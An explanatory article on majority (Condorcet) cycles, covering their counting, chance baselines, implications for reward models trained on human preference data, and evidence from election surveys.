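# Measuring how often majority cycles occur in human and AI preference data

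## What a majority cycle is and what preference data record

A majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, arises when most people prefer option A to option B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet described the pattern in 1785. Cycles make it hard to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, whether the options are candidates in an election or alternative responses to the same prompt in the training of AI language models. How often researchers find cycles depends a good deal on what they count and how much they ask of each person.

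Three voters are enough to produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives the standard case:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 put A above B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 put B above C, and voters 2 and 3 put C above A, so B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Whichever option the group picks, two of its three members prefer the same other option.

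A profile is the collection of everyone's rankings. The majority relation records which option wins each pairwise comparison, here A over B, B over C and C over A. The margin on a pair is the majority's share minus one half. Every pair in the table has a two-thirds majority, so each margin is about 17 percentage points. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in pairwise majority comparison, and this profile has none.

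The same cycle can occur in larger groups. Suppose everyone in a population holds one of these three rankings. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a paper on training language models, uses this case and notes that the cycle appears when each ranking is held by less than half the population. Everyone except the people who rank B, C, A prefers A to B, so A beats B as long as those people are a minority, and the same goes for the other two pairs.

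### Consistent people, inconsistent groups

Each voter in the table has a clear first, second and third choice, and the cycle appears only when someone adds up the votes. A single person can also have cyclic preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but that is a different phenomenon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many authors hold that a voting method should ignore such a person's ballot, and Condorcet argued forcefully for this. He discovered that majority cycles can still occur after those ballots are removed.

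Individual inconsistency is common in AI preference data and does not have to involve circular preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people score AI responses. It counted an inconsistency whenever one annotator's scores for two closely similar prompt-and-response pairs differed by 15 points or more. Such gaps were routine for the typical annotator, not just for a careless few. They are evidence of how consistent individual raters are, not of a majority cycle. Inconsistent answers can, however, make a majority cycle seem to exist.

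Small samples can also produce a cycle that the population doesn't have, even when raters are perfectly steady. If 60% of a large population rank three options A, B, C, 20% rank them B, C, A and 20% rank them C, A, B, there is no cycle, because A beats B by 80 to 20, B beats C by 80 to 20, and A beats C by 60 to 40. But a panel (a group who all judge the same options) of three randomly drawn raters will contain one person with each ranking about 14% of the time, and its majority votes will then form a cycle. This is an apparent cycle, meaning one seen in the collected labels. A population cycle is one in the majority preferences of the whole group from which the raters come. An apparent cycle may or may not reflect a population cycle.

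### When cycles cannot happen

Some kinds of disagreement cannot produce a cycle. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black considered committees choosing among motions such as different levels of a tax, where we would expect each member to have a favourite level and to like the others less the further they lie above or below it. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) illustrates what this excludes with a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%, followed by 70% and then 40%. A profile is single-peaked, and so cannot produce a majority cycle, if the options can be arranged on one line so that every person's preferences fall away from their favourite in this way. The condition compares only options on the same side of the favourite, so someone whose favourite is 20% can rank either 10% or 40% second.

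Suppose three options lie on a line in the order A, B, C. Four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked (ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA). The other two, ACB and CAB, put B last, so preference falls in the middle of the line and rises again. Any of the three options could be placed in the middle, so a profile on three options is single-peaked exactly when there is at least one option that nobody ranks last. The three-voter profile is not single-peaked, because voter 1 puts C last, voter 2 puts A last and voter 3 puts B last.

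Black's theorem, as Vlek summarises it in *Duncan Black*, is that a committee with single-peaked preferences will adopt the favourite of its median member. With an odd number of voters, the whole majority relation is also free of cycles. Elkind and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose three options, A, B and C, form a cycle, with B in the middle of the line. In either direction, one of the outer options beats B and the other outer option beats that one. Say A beats B and C beats A. Two majorities of the same electorate share at least one voter, so somebody prefers C to A and A to B. That voter ranks B last, which single-peakedness forbids. An even number of voters allows ties, which can stop the majority relation from being an ordering, but a cycle of strict majorities remains impossible.

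Single-peaked preferences rule out a majority cycle, but the theorem does not imply that other preferences produce one. Feld and Grofman stress that a group's majority preferences can look single-peaked even when many of its members' preferences do not fit the same ordering. In the 60/20/20 population, every option is somebody's last choice, so the profile is not single-peaked, yet the majority ranks the options A, B, C without a cycle. A measured departure from single-peakedness therefore shows only that a cycle is possible.

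### Three ways of counting

A cycle rate is the share of units that contain a majority cycle, but studies use different units. Some report the share of all triples (sets of three options) that are cyclic. Others report the share of profiles, one per election or prompt, that contain any cycle. Many instead report the share of profiles without a Condorcet winner. These three rates are equal when there are three options and no ties, but they can differ widely with four or more options.

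*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four responses. Each cell below shows the percentage of people who prefer the row response to the column response.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51 | 46 | 47 |
| B | 49 | – | 51 | 48 |
| C | 54 | 49 | – | 49 |
| D | 53 | 52 | 51 | – |

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but D beats all three. Of the four possible triples, only the one without D is cyclic. The cycle rate is therefore 25% if researchers count cyclic triples, 100% if they count profiles with any cycle, and 0% if they count profiles without a Condorcet winner, since D is one.

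The right count depends on the use. A cycle among the runners-up matters for ordering or scoring all four responses, but not for picking only the best one. Liu and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback, a training method in which two language models compete to give the responses people prefer, would settle on D in this example.

The counts constrain one another. If there are no ties, a profile without a Condorcet winner must contain a cycle, because every option loses to some other option, and following these defeats through a finite list eventually leads back to an option already visited. Liu and colleagues also prove that a cycle of any length implies a cyclic triple, so checking every triple will find every profile that has a cycle. The share of profiles with any cycle is sensitive to the number of options. Ten options contain 120 triples, and under some assumptions about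 random rankings a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of options grows. This share is therefore not comparable between three-candidate and ten-candidate elections.

Studies of majority cycles need a rule for ties. Elkind and colleagues describe a profile of six voters and five options in which c, d and e beat one another in a cycle, each time by four votes to two, while every contest involving a or b ends three to three. This profile has no Condorcet winner under a strict definition, but a and b both qualify under a weaker one, which requires only that an option never lose. Panels with an even number of raters often produce ties, so a study that counts missing winners without separating ties from cycles will report too many cycles.

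### Why one score per response cannot reproduce a cycle

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way to fit a language model to people's preferences. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, a single number. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

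The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ at

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}.$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of about 0.69 gives two thirds.

No three scores can reproduce a majority cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about the Bradley–Terry model, but the limit does not depend on that model's formula. Liu and colleagues require only that the majority's choice in each pair get the higher score, and prove that, barring ties, such scores exist if and only if there is no cycle. The "if" half holds because, without a cycle,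 the majority relation puts the responses in order, and any numbers that decrease along that order will work as scores.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes more than this, because it also constrains the sizes of the majorities. In the 60/20/20 population, 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, so the odds are four to one in each case. Under the model these odds multiply to sixteen to one, so 94% should prefer A to C, but only 60% do. The model fits badly even though there is no cycle, so a poor fit is not by itself evidence of one.

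When there is a cycle, the fitted scores depend on which pairs are compared. In the population split equally among the three rankings, each majority is two thirds. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are identical, and the model predicts an even split on every pair. If C and A are never compared, A gets the highest score and the model predicts that 80% will prefer A to C, although two thirds actually prefer C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* treats this sensitivity to the choice of comparisons as a key limitation of RLHF.

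Some reward models rate a response on several qualities, but as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) observes, they still combine the ratings into one number before making a decision, so they cannot represent a cycle either. Models that take in two responses together and output a preference between them can represent a cycle, but they need more computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses.

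### Four kinds of data

The raters' task determines how much of the majority relation a researcher can observe. Complete rankings, in which every person orders all the options, provide the most information. Each ranking shows which option in every pair the person prefers, so a researcher can calculate all the majorities, all the margins and all three counts of cycles by addition. The same people judge every pair, so differences between pairs can't come from differences in who judged them. These people may still not be representative of the population.

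If a person scores each option, sorting the scores gives a ranking. Only the order within each rater's scores counts, so it doesn't matter if one rater is more generous than another. On a five-point scale, a rater with more than five options must tie some of them. Ratings also can't record a cycle in one person's preferences, because numbers always have an order, even if that person would have gone in a circle when comparing pairs. Further processing can discard more information. UltraFeedback, a dataset for training language models, began with ratings of several responses per prompt. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes turning such ratings into training pairs by matching the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. This leaves a single pair, which cannot contain a cycle.

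A third kind of dataset, such as MultiPref, has several people's labels on each pair but no individual rankings. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that each MultiPref comparison has four labels, two from annotators with a relevant graduate degree and two from ordinary crowdworkers, drawn from a pool of 227 people. Four labels give a majority and a rough margin, except when they split two and two. They can show a cycle only if the same prompt has a third response and all three pairs have labels. Even then, nobody can check whether individuals were consistent if different people judged each pair. Data with several labels are also scarce. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent judgments of every response, and found that many open datasets had many annotators but gave each of them a separate set of responses to rate.

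The sparsest preference data have one label per pair, which is typical of RLHF. To make its training data realistic, *ResponseRank* kept one of MultiPref's four labels at random and dropped the other three. Annotators often give a finer answer than the label preserves. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work offered eight grades of preference between two responses, but the reward model was trained only on which response was preferred. A single label also doesn't show whether 51% or 99% of people would have agreed with it. If three such labels form a loop, the cause may be a majority cycle in the population, disagreement among three people who are each consistent, or one annotator's mistake, and the labels alone can't show which.

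## How many cycles chance alone would produce

Whether a measured cycle rate is high or low depends on how many cycles would occur if people's preferences had nothing in common. The standard baseline is impartial culture, the assumption that each person picks a ranking independently and uniformly at random from all possible rankings. With three options there are six rankings, so each person has a one-in-six chance of picking any given one.

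### Three voters and three options

Three voters can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, all equally likely under impartial culture. In a loop where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each majority needs at least two votes, so the loop needs at least six. A voter with a consistent ranking can supply at most two of those votes, because anyone who puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. Three voters can therefore produce the loop only if each supplies exactly two votes and disagrees with a different majority. This requires one voter to rank the options A, B, C, another B, C, A and the third C, A, B.

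There are six ways to assign those rankings to three people. The opposite cycle occurs when the three people hold the rankings ACB, CBA and BAC, which can also be assigned in six ways. So 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or 5.6%, are cyclic.

The same counting shows that four voters can never produce a cyclic triple. Each majority would need three votes, nine in all, and four voters can supply only eight. Liu and colleagues prove this and show that four voters can still form a cycle of four options. If they rank the options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three to one. A ties with C and B ties with D, so no triple is cyclic. The rule that every cycle contains a cyclic triple therefore depends on there being no ties.

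### More voters and more options

With more voters the cycle rate rises a little. The figures that Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, collects from earlier work imply 6.9% for five voters, 8.2% for fifteen and 8.8% in the limit. The limit has an exact formula:

$$P(\text{cycle}) = \frac{3}{2\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{1}{3}\right) - \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.088.$$

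If the three pairwise results were independent coin flips, two of the eight equally likely outcomes would be cycles, a rate of 25%. The rate is much lower than that because no individual voter's ranking contains a cycle. Of the three rankings that put A above B, only one also puts B above C. A large vote for A over B therefore tends to come with a small vote for B over C, with a correlation of −1/3. In a large electorate, the three vote differences approximately follow a normal distribution, and the formula gives the chance that three normal variables with these correlations all have the same sign.

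These cycles have tiny margins. Harrison-Trainor notes that one candidate's lead over another is usually around the square root of the number of voters. With a million voters, that is a lead of about a thousand votes, or about 50.05% to 49.95%. A cycle with wide margins in a large sample is therefore very unlikely to come from impartial culture.

The number of options matters more than the number of voters. The table, calculated from Harrison-Trainor's figures, shows the percentage of profiles with no Condorcet winner.

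| Options | 3 voters | 5 voters | Many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 13.9 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 25.1 |
| 6 | 20.2 | 25.1 | 31.5 |
| 8 | 27.1 | 33.4 | 41.5 |

With ten options and many voters, the figure is 49%. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand, Noy and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the limit with any number of options and explains why it is already a good approximation for an odd number of voters.

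The share of cyclic triples does not depend on the number of options, because any three options in a random ranking are in random order. It is 5.6% with three voters and 8.8% with many. The share of profiles with any cycle grows fastest as options are added. With many voters, it is 26% for four options and 47% for five. With five voters and four options, it is about 21%. A study that finds cycles in 20% of its profiles could therefore be well above chance or slightly below it, depending on the number of voters and options.

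### Condorcet winners when there are very many options

Garman and Kamien in 1968, and DeMeyer and Plott in 1970, conjectured that under impartial culture the chance of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as options multiply, for any fixed odd number of voters above one. Robert May proved this in 1971. May also found that with three voters and a large number $n$ of options the chance is about $2.78/\sqrt{n}$, or roughly 28% for 100 options and 9% for 1,000. For larger groups nobody knew how fast it fell until Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, showed that with $2k-1$ voters it is approximately

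$$C_k \, n^{-(k-1)/k},$$

where $C_k$ depends only on the number of voters. Five voters give $n^{-2/3}$, and for larger groups the exponent gets close to −1.

A rough calculation shows where the exponent for three voters comes from. Suppose each voter ranks a fraction $x$ of the $n$ options above A. Any given rival then has about an $x^2$ chance of ranking above A for two particular voters, which is enough to beat A. A is likely to beat all its rivals only if $x$ is around $1/\sqrt{n}$ or smaller. The chance that A ranks this high for all three voters is about $(1/\sqrt{n})^3$. Any of the $n$ options could be the one that beats all the others, so the chance that such an option exists is about $n \times n^{-3/2} = 1/\sqrt{n}$.

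Adding voters doesn't help produce a Condorcet winner, because under impartial culture there is no best option for a larger group to find. Pittel (2025) proved in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* that the chance of a Condorcet winner still tends to zero as the numbers of voters and options both grow, provided that the number of voters grows much faster than the fourth power of the number of options.

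### The Luce model

Responses to a prompt are rarely all equally good. Liu and colleagues, whose paper the *Annals of Statistics* has accepted, therefore extend these results to the Luce model, in which some responses can be more popular than others. Each response $y_i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. A person picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The probability of a complete ranking is

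$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_{i+1} + \cdots + \lambda_n}.$$

If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, a person puts A first with probability 4/7 and then B second with probability 2/3, so 38% of people rank them A, B, C. Equal weights make every ranking equally likely, which is the impartial culture model.

Liu and colleagues assume that every labeler (rater) has a strict ranking of all $n$ responses, and that labelers draw their rankings independently from the same Luce distribution. All weights lie between two positive bounds, $a$ and $b$, which stay the same however many responses there are. The number of labelers, $m$, is at least three and also stays fixed. Under these assumptions

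$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that depend on $m$, $a$ and $b$. As responses multiply, a cycle somewhere among them becomes almost certain.

The proof divides the responses into separate groups of three. With four labelers it needs groups of four, because four labelers cannot produce a cyclic triple. The groups are independent and each has some minimum chance of being cyclic, so the chance that no group contains a cycle shrinks exponentially with the number of groups. With three labelers and equal weights, each group has a 17/18 chance of containing no cycle. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 43% among 30 responses, 85% among 100 and 99.7% among 300. The true chances are higher, because the proof ignores triples that span more than one group.

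Unequal weights make the guarantee much weaker. The minimum chance per group in the proof is $(a^2/6b^2)^m$. If the highest weight is twice the lowest, this is 1 in 13,824 for three labelers, and the bound does not reach 50% until there are nearly 29,000 responses. For five labelers it takes more than 16 million. The actual chance of a cycle is far higher than these minimums. For three labelers and three responses it works out at

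$$\frac{12\,(\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3)^2}{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3)^3(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)(\lambda_2+\lambda_3)(\lambda_3+\lambda_1)},$$

which is 5.6% for equal weights and 2.5% for weights of 4, 2 and 1.

A second theorem concerns Condorcet winners. Under the same assumptions, the chance that one exists falls as

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ is half the number of labelers, rounded up. This gives $n^{-1/2}$ for three labelers and $n^{-2/3}$ for five, the same exponents that May and Sauermann found for equal weights. For any even number it gives $n^{-1}$, since a response that ties with even one rival is not a Condorcet winner. The chance still tends to zero if a small enough minority of labelers, such as one in five, have rankings that do not follow the model.

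This theorem gives the rate of the decline but little information about the probability for a realistic number of responses. Even with equal weights, three labelers and a trillion responses, its upper limit on the probability is above 1 and so rules nothing out. The same paper's simulations, which cover three to six labelers and 100 to 400 responses, are more informative. In them, the probability that a given response is a Condorcet winner falls at the predicted rate.

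### Small panels and whole populations

Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model will, with high probability, be unable to capture human preferences. For the population in the Luce model this doesn't follow. The probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$ is

$$P(y_i \succ y_j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of each weight as the score. A response with a higher weight beats every response with a lower one, and responses with equal weights tie, so the population has no cycles. A reward model with the right scores would reproduce every majority in this population and the exact size of each.

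The cycles come from sampling a panel of labelers. Liu and colleagues define the preference for one response over another as the expected fraction of individuals who prefer it, which describes a population, but their proofs use the fraction of the $m$ labelers. With three labelers, a response that 60% of the population prefers will lose the vote about 35% of the time. Hundreds of responses contain a vast number of triples, and these errors will almost certainly produce cycles in some of them. A reward model that fails to reproduce these apparent cycles loses no information about the population's preferences.

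One of the simulated cases shows how a small panel can miss its population's Condorcet winner. A single response has about 1.65 times the weight of every other, so it beats each rival with 62% of the population's vote. When three to six people judge hundreds of responses, at least one rival still usually ties with or beats it. The chance that it wins every comparison tends to zero if the panel stays the same size and the number of responses grows. But with 300 responses, that chance tends to one as the panel grows, and a standard bound on sampling error shows that 350 people would identify the winner more than 99% of the time. In *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, a work of voting theory, Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman similarly ask how likely a voting procedure applied to a sample is to match the population's majority preferences.

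Sometimes the panel is the whole group that matters, such as a committee choosing among many proposals. A cycle in its votes is then a real cycle, and the theorem applies directly. AI developers, however, mostly use labelers as a sample of a much larger group. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that labelers typically rank only a few responses, whereas their results describe what happens as the number of responses grows without limit.

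The bounds on the weights matter too. If no weight is more than three times another, at least a quarter of the population prefers the worst response to the best, and this must still hold when new responses are added. That may be reasonable for several competent drafts of a poem, but it is less plausible for a list that includes wrong answers and gibberish. The model also gives everyone the same distribution of tastes, so a population cycle would need something the model leaves out, such as separate groups with different typical rankings.

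Liu and colleagues also sampled different ways of dividing a population among the six rankings of three responses, and about 6% produced a cycle. The exact figure is one in sixteen if every division is equally likely, an assumption known as impartial anonymous culture. Like impartial culture, this is a baseline, and real populations may not be spread evenly over the possible divisions.

### Is impartial culture a useful baseline?

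Critics have long objected that nobody's preferences look like impartial culture. Some options are better than others, and people who like one beach house tend to like other beach houses, to adapt an example of Sauermann's. In *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, List (2001) points out that real cycles are much less common than impartial culture would suggest, and calls the assumption "a rather unstable limiting case". Under impartial culture, every pair of options is exactly tied in the population, so even a large electorate never settles on an order. Moving a small amount of probability from one ranking to another can be enough to break the ties, and the chance of a cycle then tends to zero as the number of voters grows. The chance can instead tend to one if the change creates a majority cycle in the population itself. List argues that this is less likely because it requires several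 conditions to hold at once.

The usual reply is that impartial culture is a benchmark, not a forecast. In *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) prove that for three options and an infinitely large sample, no population gives a higher chance of a cycle than impartial culture does, unless its own majority preferences are already intransitive. They conjecture that the same holds for more options. In simulations they cite with three options and about a million voters, allowing people to rank options as equal lowers the rate of cycles from 8.8% to 5.6%. On this view, a rate well below 8.8% in a large sample is unsurprising and is little evidence of why people agree, because almost any departure from pure chance would lower it.

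The restriction to infinite samples matters for AI data, where panels are small. In the 60/20/20 population described earlier, which has no cycle, 14% of three-person panels are cyclic, well above the 5.6% that impartial culture gives. The rate can be even higher in larger panels. Tsetlin and colleagues describe a population in which just over half of people rank the options A, B, C, and the rest divide equally between B, C, A and C, A, B. A beats B and B beats C by about three to one, but A barely beats C. In a panel of a hundred, A will nearly always beat B and B will nearly always beat C, but C will beat A almost half the time, creating a cycle. A rate above the impartial-culture baseline therefore does not prove that the population has a cycle.

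Researchers can avoid relying too much on one assumption by using several. *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes* (Brandt, Geist and Strobel, 2016) used real preference data as well as impartial culture and four other models of random preferences, including one that places voters and options in a two-dimensional space.

The lowest possible chance of a Condorcet winner sets the highest rate of cycles that panels could show. Gehrlein had argued that impartial culture gives this minimum, but Sauermann disproved this by finding the true minimum for any odd number of voters and any number of options. It occurs when the population is divided equally among rankings that follow the same loop but start at different points. For three options, this is the standard cyclic population. The result doesn't contradict Tsetlin and colleagues, who exclude populations that are already cyclic.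 For three voters and three options, the minimum is 7/9, so even when two thirds of the population agree with each preference in the cycle, only 22% of three-person panels will show it.

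## Cycles in elections and political surveys

Real electorates produce far fewer majority cycles than impartial culture would. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), Barbaro and Kurella searched survey data from 253 national elections in 59 countries for cycles that left no Condorcet winner. They found none in 212 parliamentary elections and one in 41 presidential elections. With six options, roughly the number in these surveys, impartial culture would leave about 31% of large electorates without a Condorcet winner.

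### From ratings to majorities

The data come from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, in which national teams ask representative samples of voters the same questions after an election. The surveys cover elections from 1996 to 2021 and include 424,413 respondents, or about 1,700 per election. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like.

Barbaro and Kurella derived each respondent's ranking of the parties from the ratings that respondent gave. A respondent who rated two parties equally counts as indifferent and does not affect the result for that pair. A party wins a pair if more respondents prefer it than prefer its rival, so those who prefer the winner can be well under half of the sample.

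Many respondents left some parties unrated, and the main analysis ranks those parties below every party the respondent did rate. That could hide cycles, because if most people skip the same obscure parties, those parties will lose to all the well-known ones. Barbaro and Kurella therefore reran the analysis, filling each gap with the median of other people's ratings of the party. This changed some of the Condorcet winners but hardly changed the number of cycles. Both methods treat everyone who skipped a party alike, so neither can show whether those people would have disagreed with one another.

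### Two checks on the result

A sample of 1,700 people can contain a cycle that doesn't exist in the electorate, or miss one that does. Barbaro and Kurella used the bootstrap to estimate how much sampling could affect their results. For each election, they drew a new sample of the same size from the survey's respondents, with replacement, so some people appeared several times and others not at all. They recalculated every majority and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. The results vary across these resamples roughly as we would expect them to vary across repeated surveys of the same electorate. The bootstrap cannot correct a survey that reached an unrepresentative group of people.

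The other check allows for noise in the ratings, since a person who gives a party 6 today might give it 7 tomorrow. Barbaro and Kurella added a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating, again 10,000 times per election. This breaks nearly all ties and reverses about 15% of the preferences based on a one-point gap. The respondents stay the same, so this check does not measure sampling error.

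In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, none of the 10,000 resamples contained a cycle that left no winner. The article names two parliamentary elections as exceptions, Peru in 2011 (18% of resamples) and Iceland in 2003 (11%). *Electronic supplementary material to ’On the Prevalence of Condorcet’s Paradox’* (2025) also lists Hong Kong in 2012 and Latvia in 2018 (both about 8%), Chile in 2017 (7%) and Romania in 2009 (6%). For Iceland, the random-noise check gave only 2%, which Barbaro and Kurella take to mean that tied ratings had inflated the bootstrap figure. But the noise check leaves out sampling error, so a low figure from it doesn't show that a high bootstrap figure is wrong.

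The only cycle in the original samples, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, is fragile, since about 74% of resamples put the candidates in a consistent order. Weighting to correct for under-represented groups of voters removes the cycle and makes Alejandro Toledo the Condorcet winner in 97% of resamples. In Croatia's 2007 election, however, weighting raised the share of resamples with a cycle from about 1% to 11%. Many of the surveys have no such weights.

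A cycle can also occur among the parties below a Condorcet winner. Of the 8,099 triples in the 253 elections, five (0.06%) are cyclic, and all but the one in Peru lie below a Condorcet winner. Under impartial culture, the rate would be 8.8%.

None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top, which would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4% if the elections were a random sample. They are not quite a random sample, because many come from the same countries and involve mostly the same parties.

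### Three close contests in the Netherlands

Cycles seem more likely when majorities are narrow, since replacing a few respondents could reverse a majority. The closest three-way contest in the study was between the centrist D66, the conservative VVD and the green party GroenLinks, in a survey of 938 respondents for the 2017 Dutch election.

| Contest | Prefer the first party | Prefer the second party | No preference |
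|---|---|---|---|
| D66 against VVD | 342 | 327 | 269 |
| VVD against GroenLinks | 376 | 368 | 194 |
| D66 against GroenLinks | 309 | 274 | 355 |

D66 is the Condorcet winner, though it received only 12% of the vote. It leads the VVD by 15 respondents, and the VVD leads GroenLinks by 8. If both results were reversed, the three parties would form a cycle, with the VVD beating D66, D66 beating GroenLinks and GroenLinks beating the VVD.

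Barbaro and Kurella argue that this is very unlikely because the only strict ranking that helps to reverse both results puts GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third, and only 50 respondents hold it. They point out that if 16 people were added to the survey, the chance of all 16 holding this ranking would be practically zero.

This argument understates the risk, because a bootstrap redraws all 938 respondents. The lead in each contest then varies from one resample to the next with a standard deviation of about 26 respondents. By a standard approximation, the lead of 15 is reversed in about 28% of resamples and the lead of 8 in about 38%. (The same calculation for Germany in 2013, where the Christian Democrats led the Social Democrats by 27 respondents, gives 25%, which is the figure Barbaro and Kurella report.)

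The two Dutch reversals occur together in about 3% of resamples, compared with the 11% or so expected if they were independent. They coincide less often because, among respondents with a preference in both contests, 521 rank the VVD above or below both other parties and only 97 rank it between them. When a resample includes more VVD supporters, the party gains on both D66 and GroenLinks, whereas a cycle requires it to gain on D66 and lose ground to GroenLinks.

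D66 must also keep its lead over GroenLinks, which brings the figure down to about 2%. The opposite cycle occurs if only D66's lead over GroenLinks reverses, but that lead is 35 respondents, so this cycle adds less than half a percentage point. The published counts therefore imply a cycle in between 2% and 3% of resamples. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.01% listed in the supplement, but it is still far less than one would expect from the narrow margins.

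### The role of ideology

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the lack of cycles to ideology. They modelled each rating as a function of the distance between the respondent and the party on a left–right scale. Respondents tend to place parties they like close to themselves, and they use the scale in different ways, so the researchers first adjusted the positions for both effects. Across 1.76 million ratings, each extra unit of distance lowered a party's rating by 2.3 points on average.

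The full model accounts for 83% of the variation in ratings, but this includes differences between respondents and between elections. The average effect of distance accounts for 51%, which is a lot for a single variable. According to the article, the effect does not vary significantly between elections, but the article's estimates have a standard deviation of 1.6 between elections, which is large compared with the average of 2.3, so ideology seems to matter much more in some countries than in others.

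Most elections also involved more than a single left–right dimension. A factor analysis, which finds the smallest number of underlying dimensions that can account for the ratings, needed three dimensions in 49% of elections and two in another 34%. In theory, majority preferences over policies with two or more dimensions are usually cyclic if any combination of policies can be put to a vote, but these respondents were judging only a handful of parties.

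Voters' preferences do not have to be perfectly single-peaked for the majority preference to be consistent. It helps if, in each triple, few people rank the ideologically central party last. Among Dutch respondents who had a single least favourite of the three parties, 125 ranked D66, the central party, last, compared with 268 for the VVD and 250 for GroenLinks.

Barbaro and Kurella also tested whether respondents ranked each party or candidate in every position equally often, and rejected this for 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates. Rejecting it rules out impartial culture and a population split evenly among the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, where each option comes first, second and third equally often. The test is weak because a population split less evenly among those three rankings could fail it and still have a cycle.

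### Why the question was open for so long

A decade earlier, the evidence looked much less clear. Adrian van Deemen reviewed it in 2014 and concluded that the practical importance of cycles was unsettled. His review found only 47 empirical studies, covering 265 elections between 1955 and 2010, according to *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021). In *Condorcet's Paradox* (2006), Gehrlein had also surveyed the literature and judged that cycles were not widespread but had clearly occurred.

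The main obstacle was a lack of data. Most elections record only each voter's first choice, so researchers had to use surveys, use ballots from universities and professional societies, or infer voters' probable preferences. Few estimated sampling error. Case studies are also a poor basis for estimating how often cycles occur, because researchers are more likely to study an election that looks paradoxical.

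Some of those studies were small but systematic. Van Deemen and Vergunst (1998), in *Empirical Evidence of Paradoxes of Voting in Dutch Elections*, checked the four national elections from 1982 to 1994. In 1994, D66 was again the Condorcet winner, with 15.5% of the vote.

Song used a much larger source, the German Politbarometer, a roughly monthly survey in which people rate leading politicians from −5 to 5. Song divided the data from 1977 to 2019 into 1,022 surveys, each with about 930 respondents and between 4 and 21 politicians. Of 181,579 triples of politicians, 206 (0.11%) were cyclic, including what Song calls semi-cycles, presumably cases where one pair is tied. No survey had a cycle among its three highest-rated politicians. The same politicians appear month after month, so the surveys amount to far fewer than 1,022 independent tests.

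Song also built a model to predict the number of cycles. It estimates how often the lower-rated of two politicians wins their head-to-head contest, and multiplies the probabilities for the three pairs in a triple. It predicted about nine cycles among the top three politicians. This was too many, probably because multiplying the probabilities treats the three contests as independent. As in the Dutch case, the same people decide all three, and a shift in opinion about one politician tends to move both of that politician's contests in the same direction.

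### A wrong winner is a bigger risk than a cycle

The bootstrap can also show what would happen with much smaller samples. Regenwetter and colleagues treated each of eight national surveys from the United States, Germany and France as a full population. They drew 10,000 samples of each size they tested, from 2 to 10,000 people, and compared three parties or candidates at a time. The table gives the percentage of samples with each result.

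| Survey | Sample size | Cycle | Correct winner | Correct full order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1996 | 5 | 3 | 63 | 29 |
| United States, 1996 | 20 | under 1 | 86 | 58 |
| United States, 1996 | 101 | about 0 | over 99 | 92 |
| Germany, 1976 | 3 | 2 | 46 | 11 |
| Germany, 1976 | 500 | about 0 | 66 | 65 |
| Germany, 1976 | 2,000 | about 0 | 81 | 81 |

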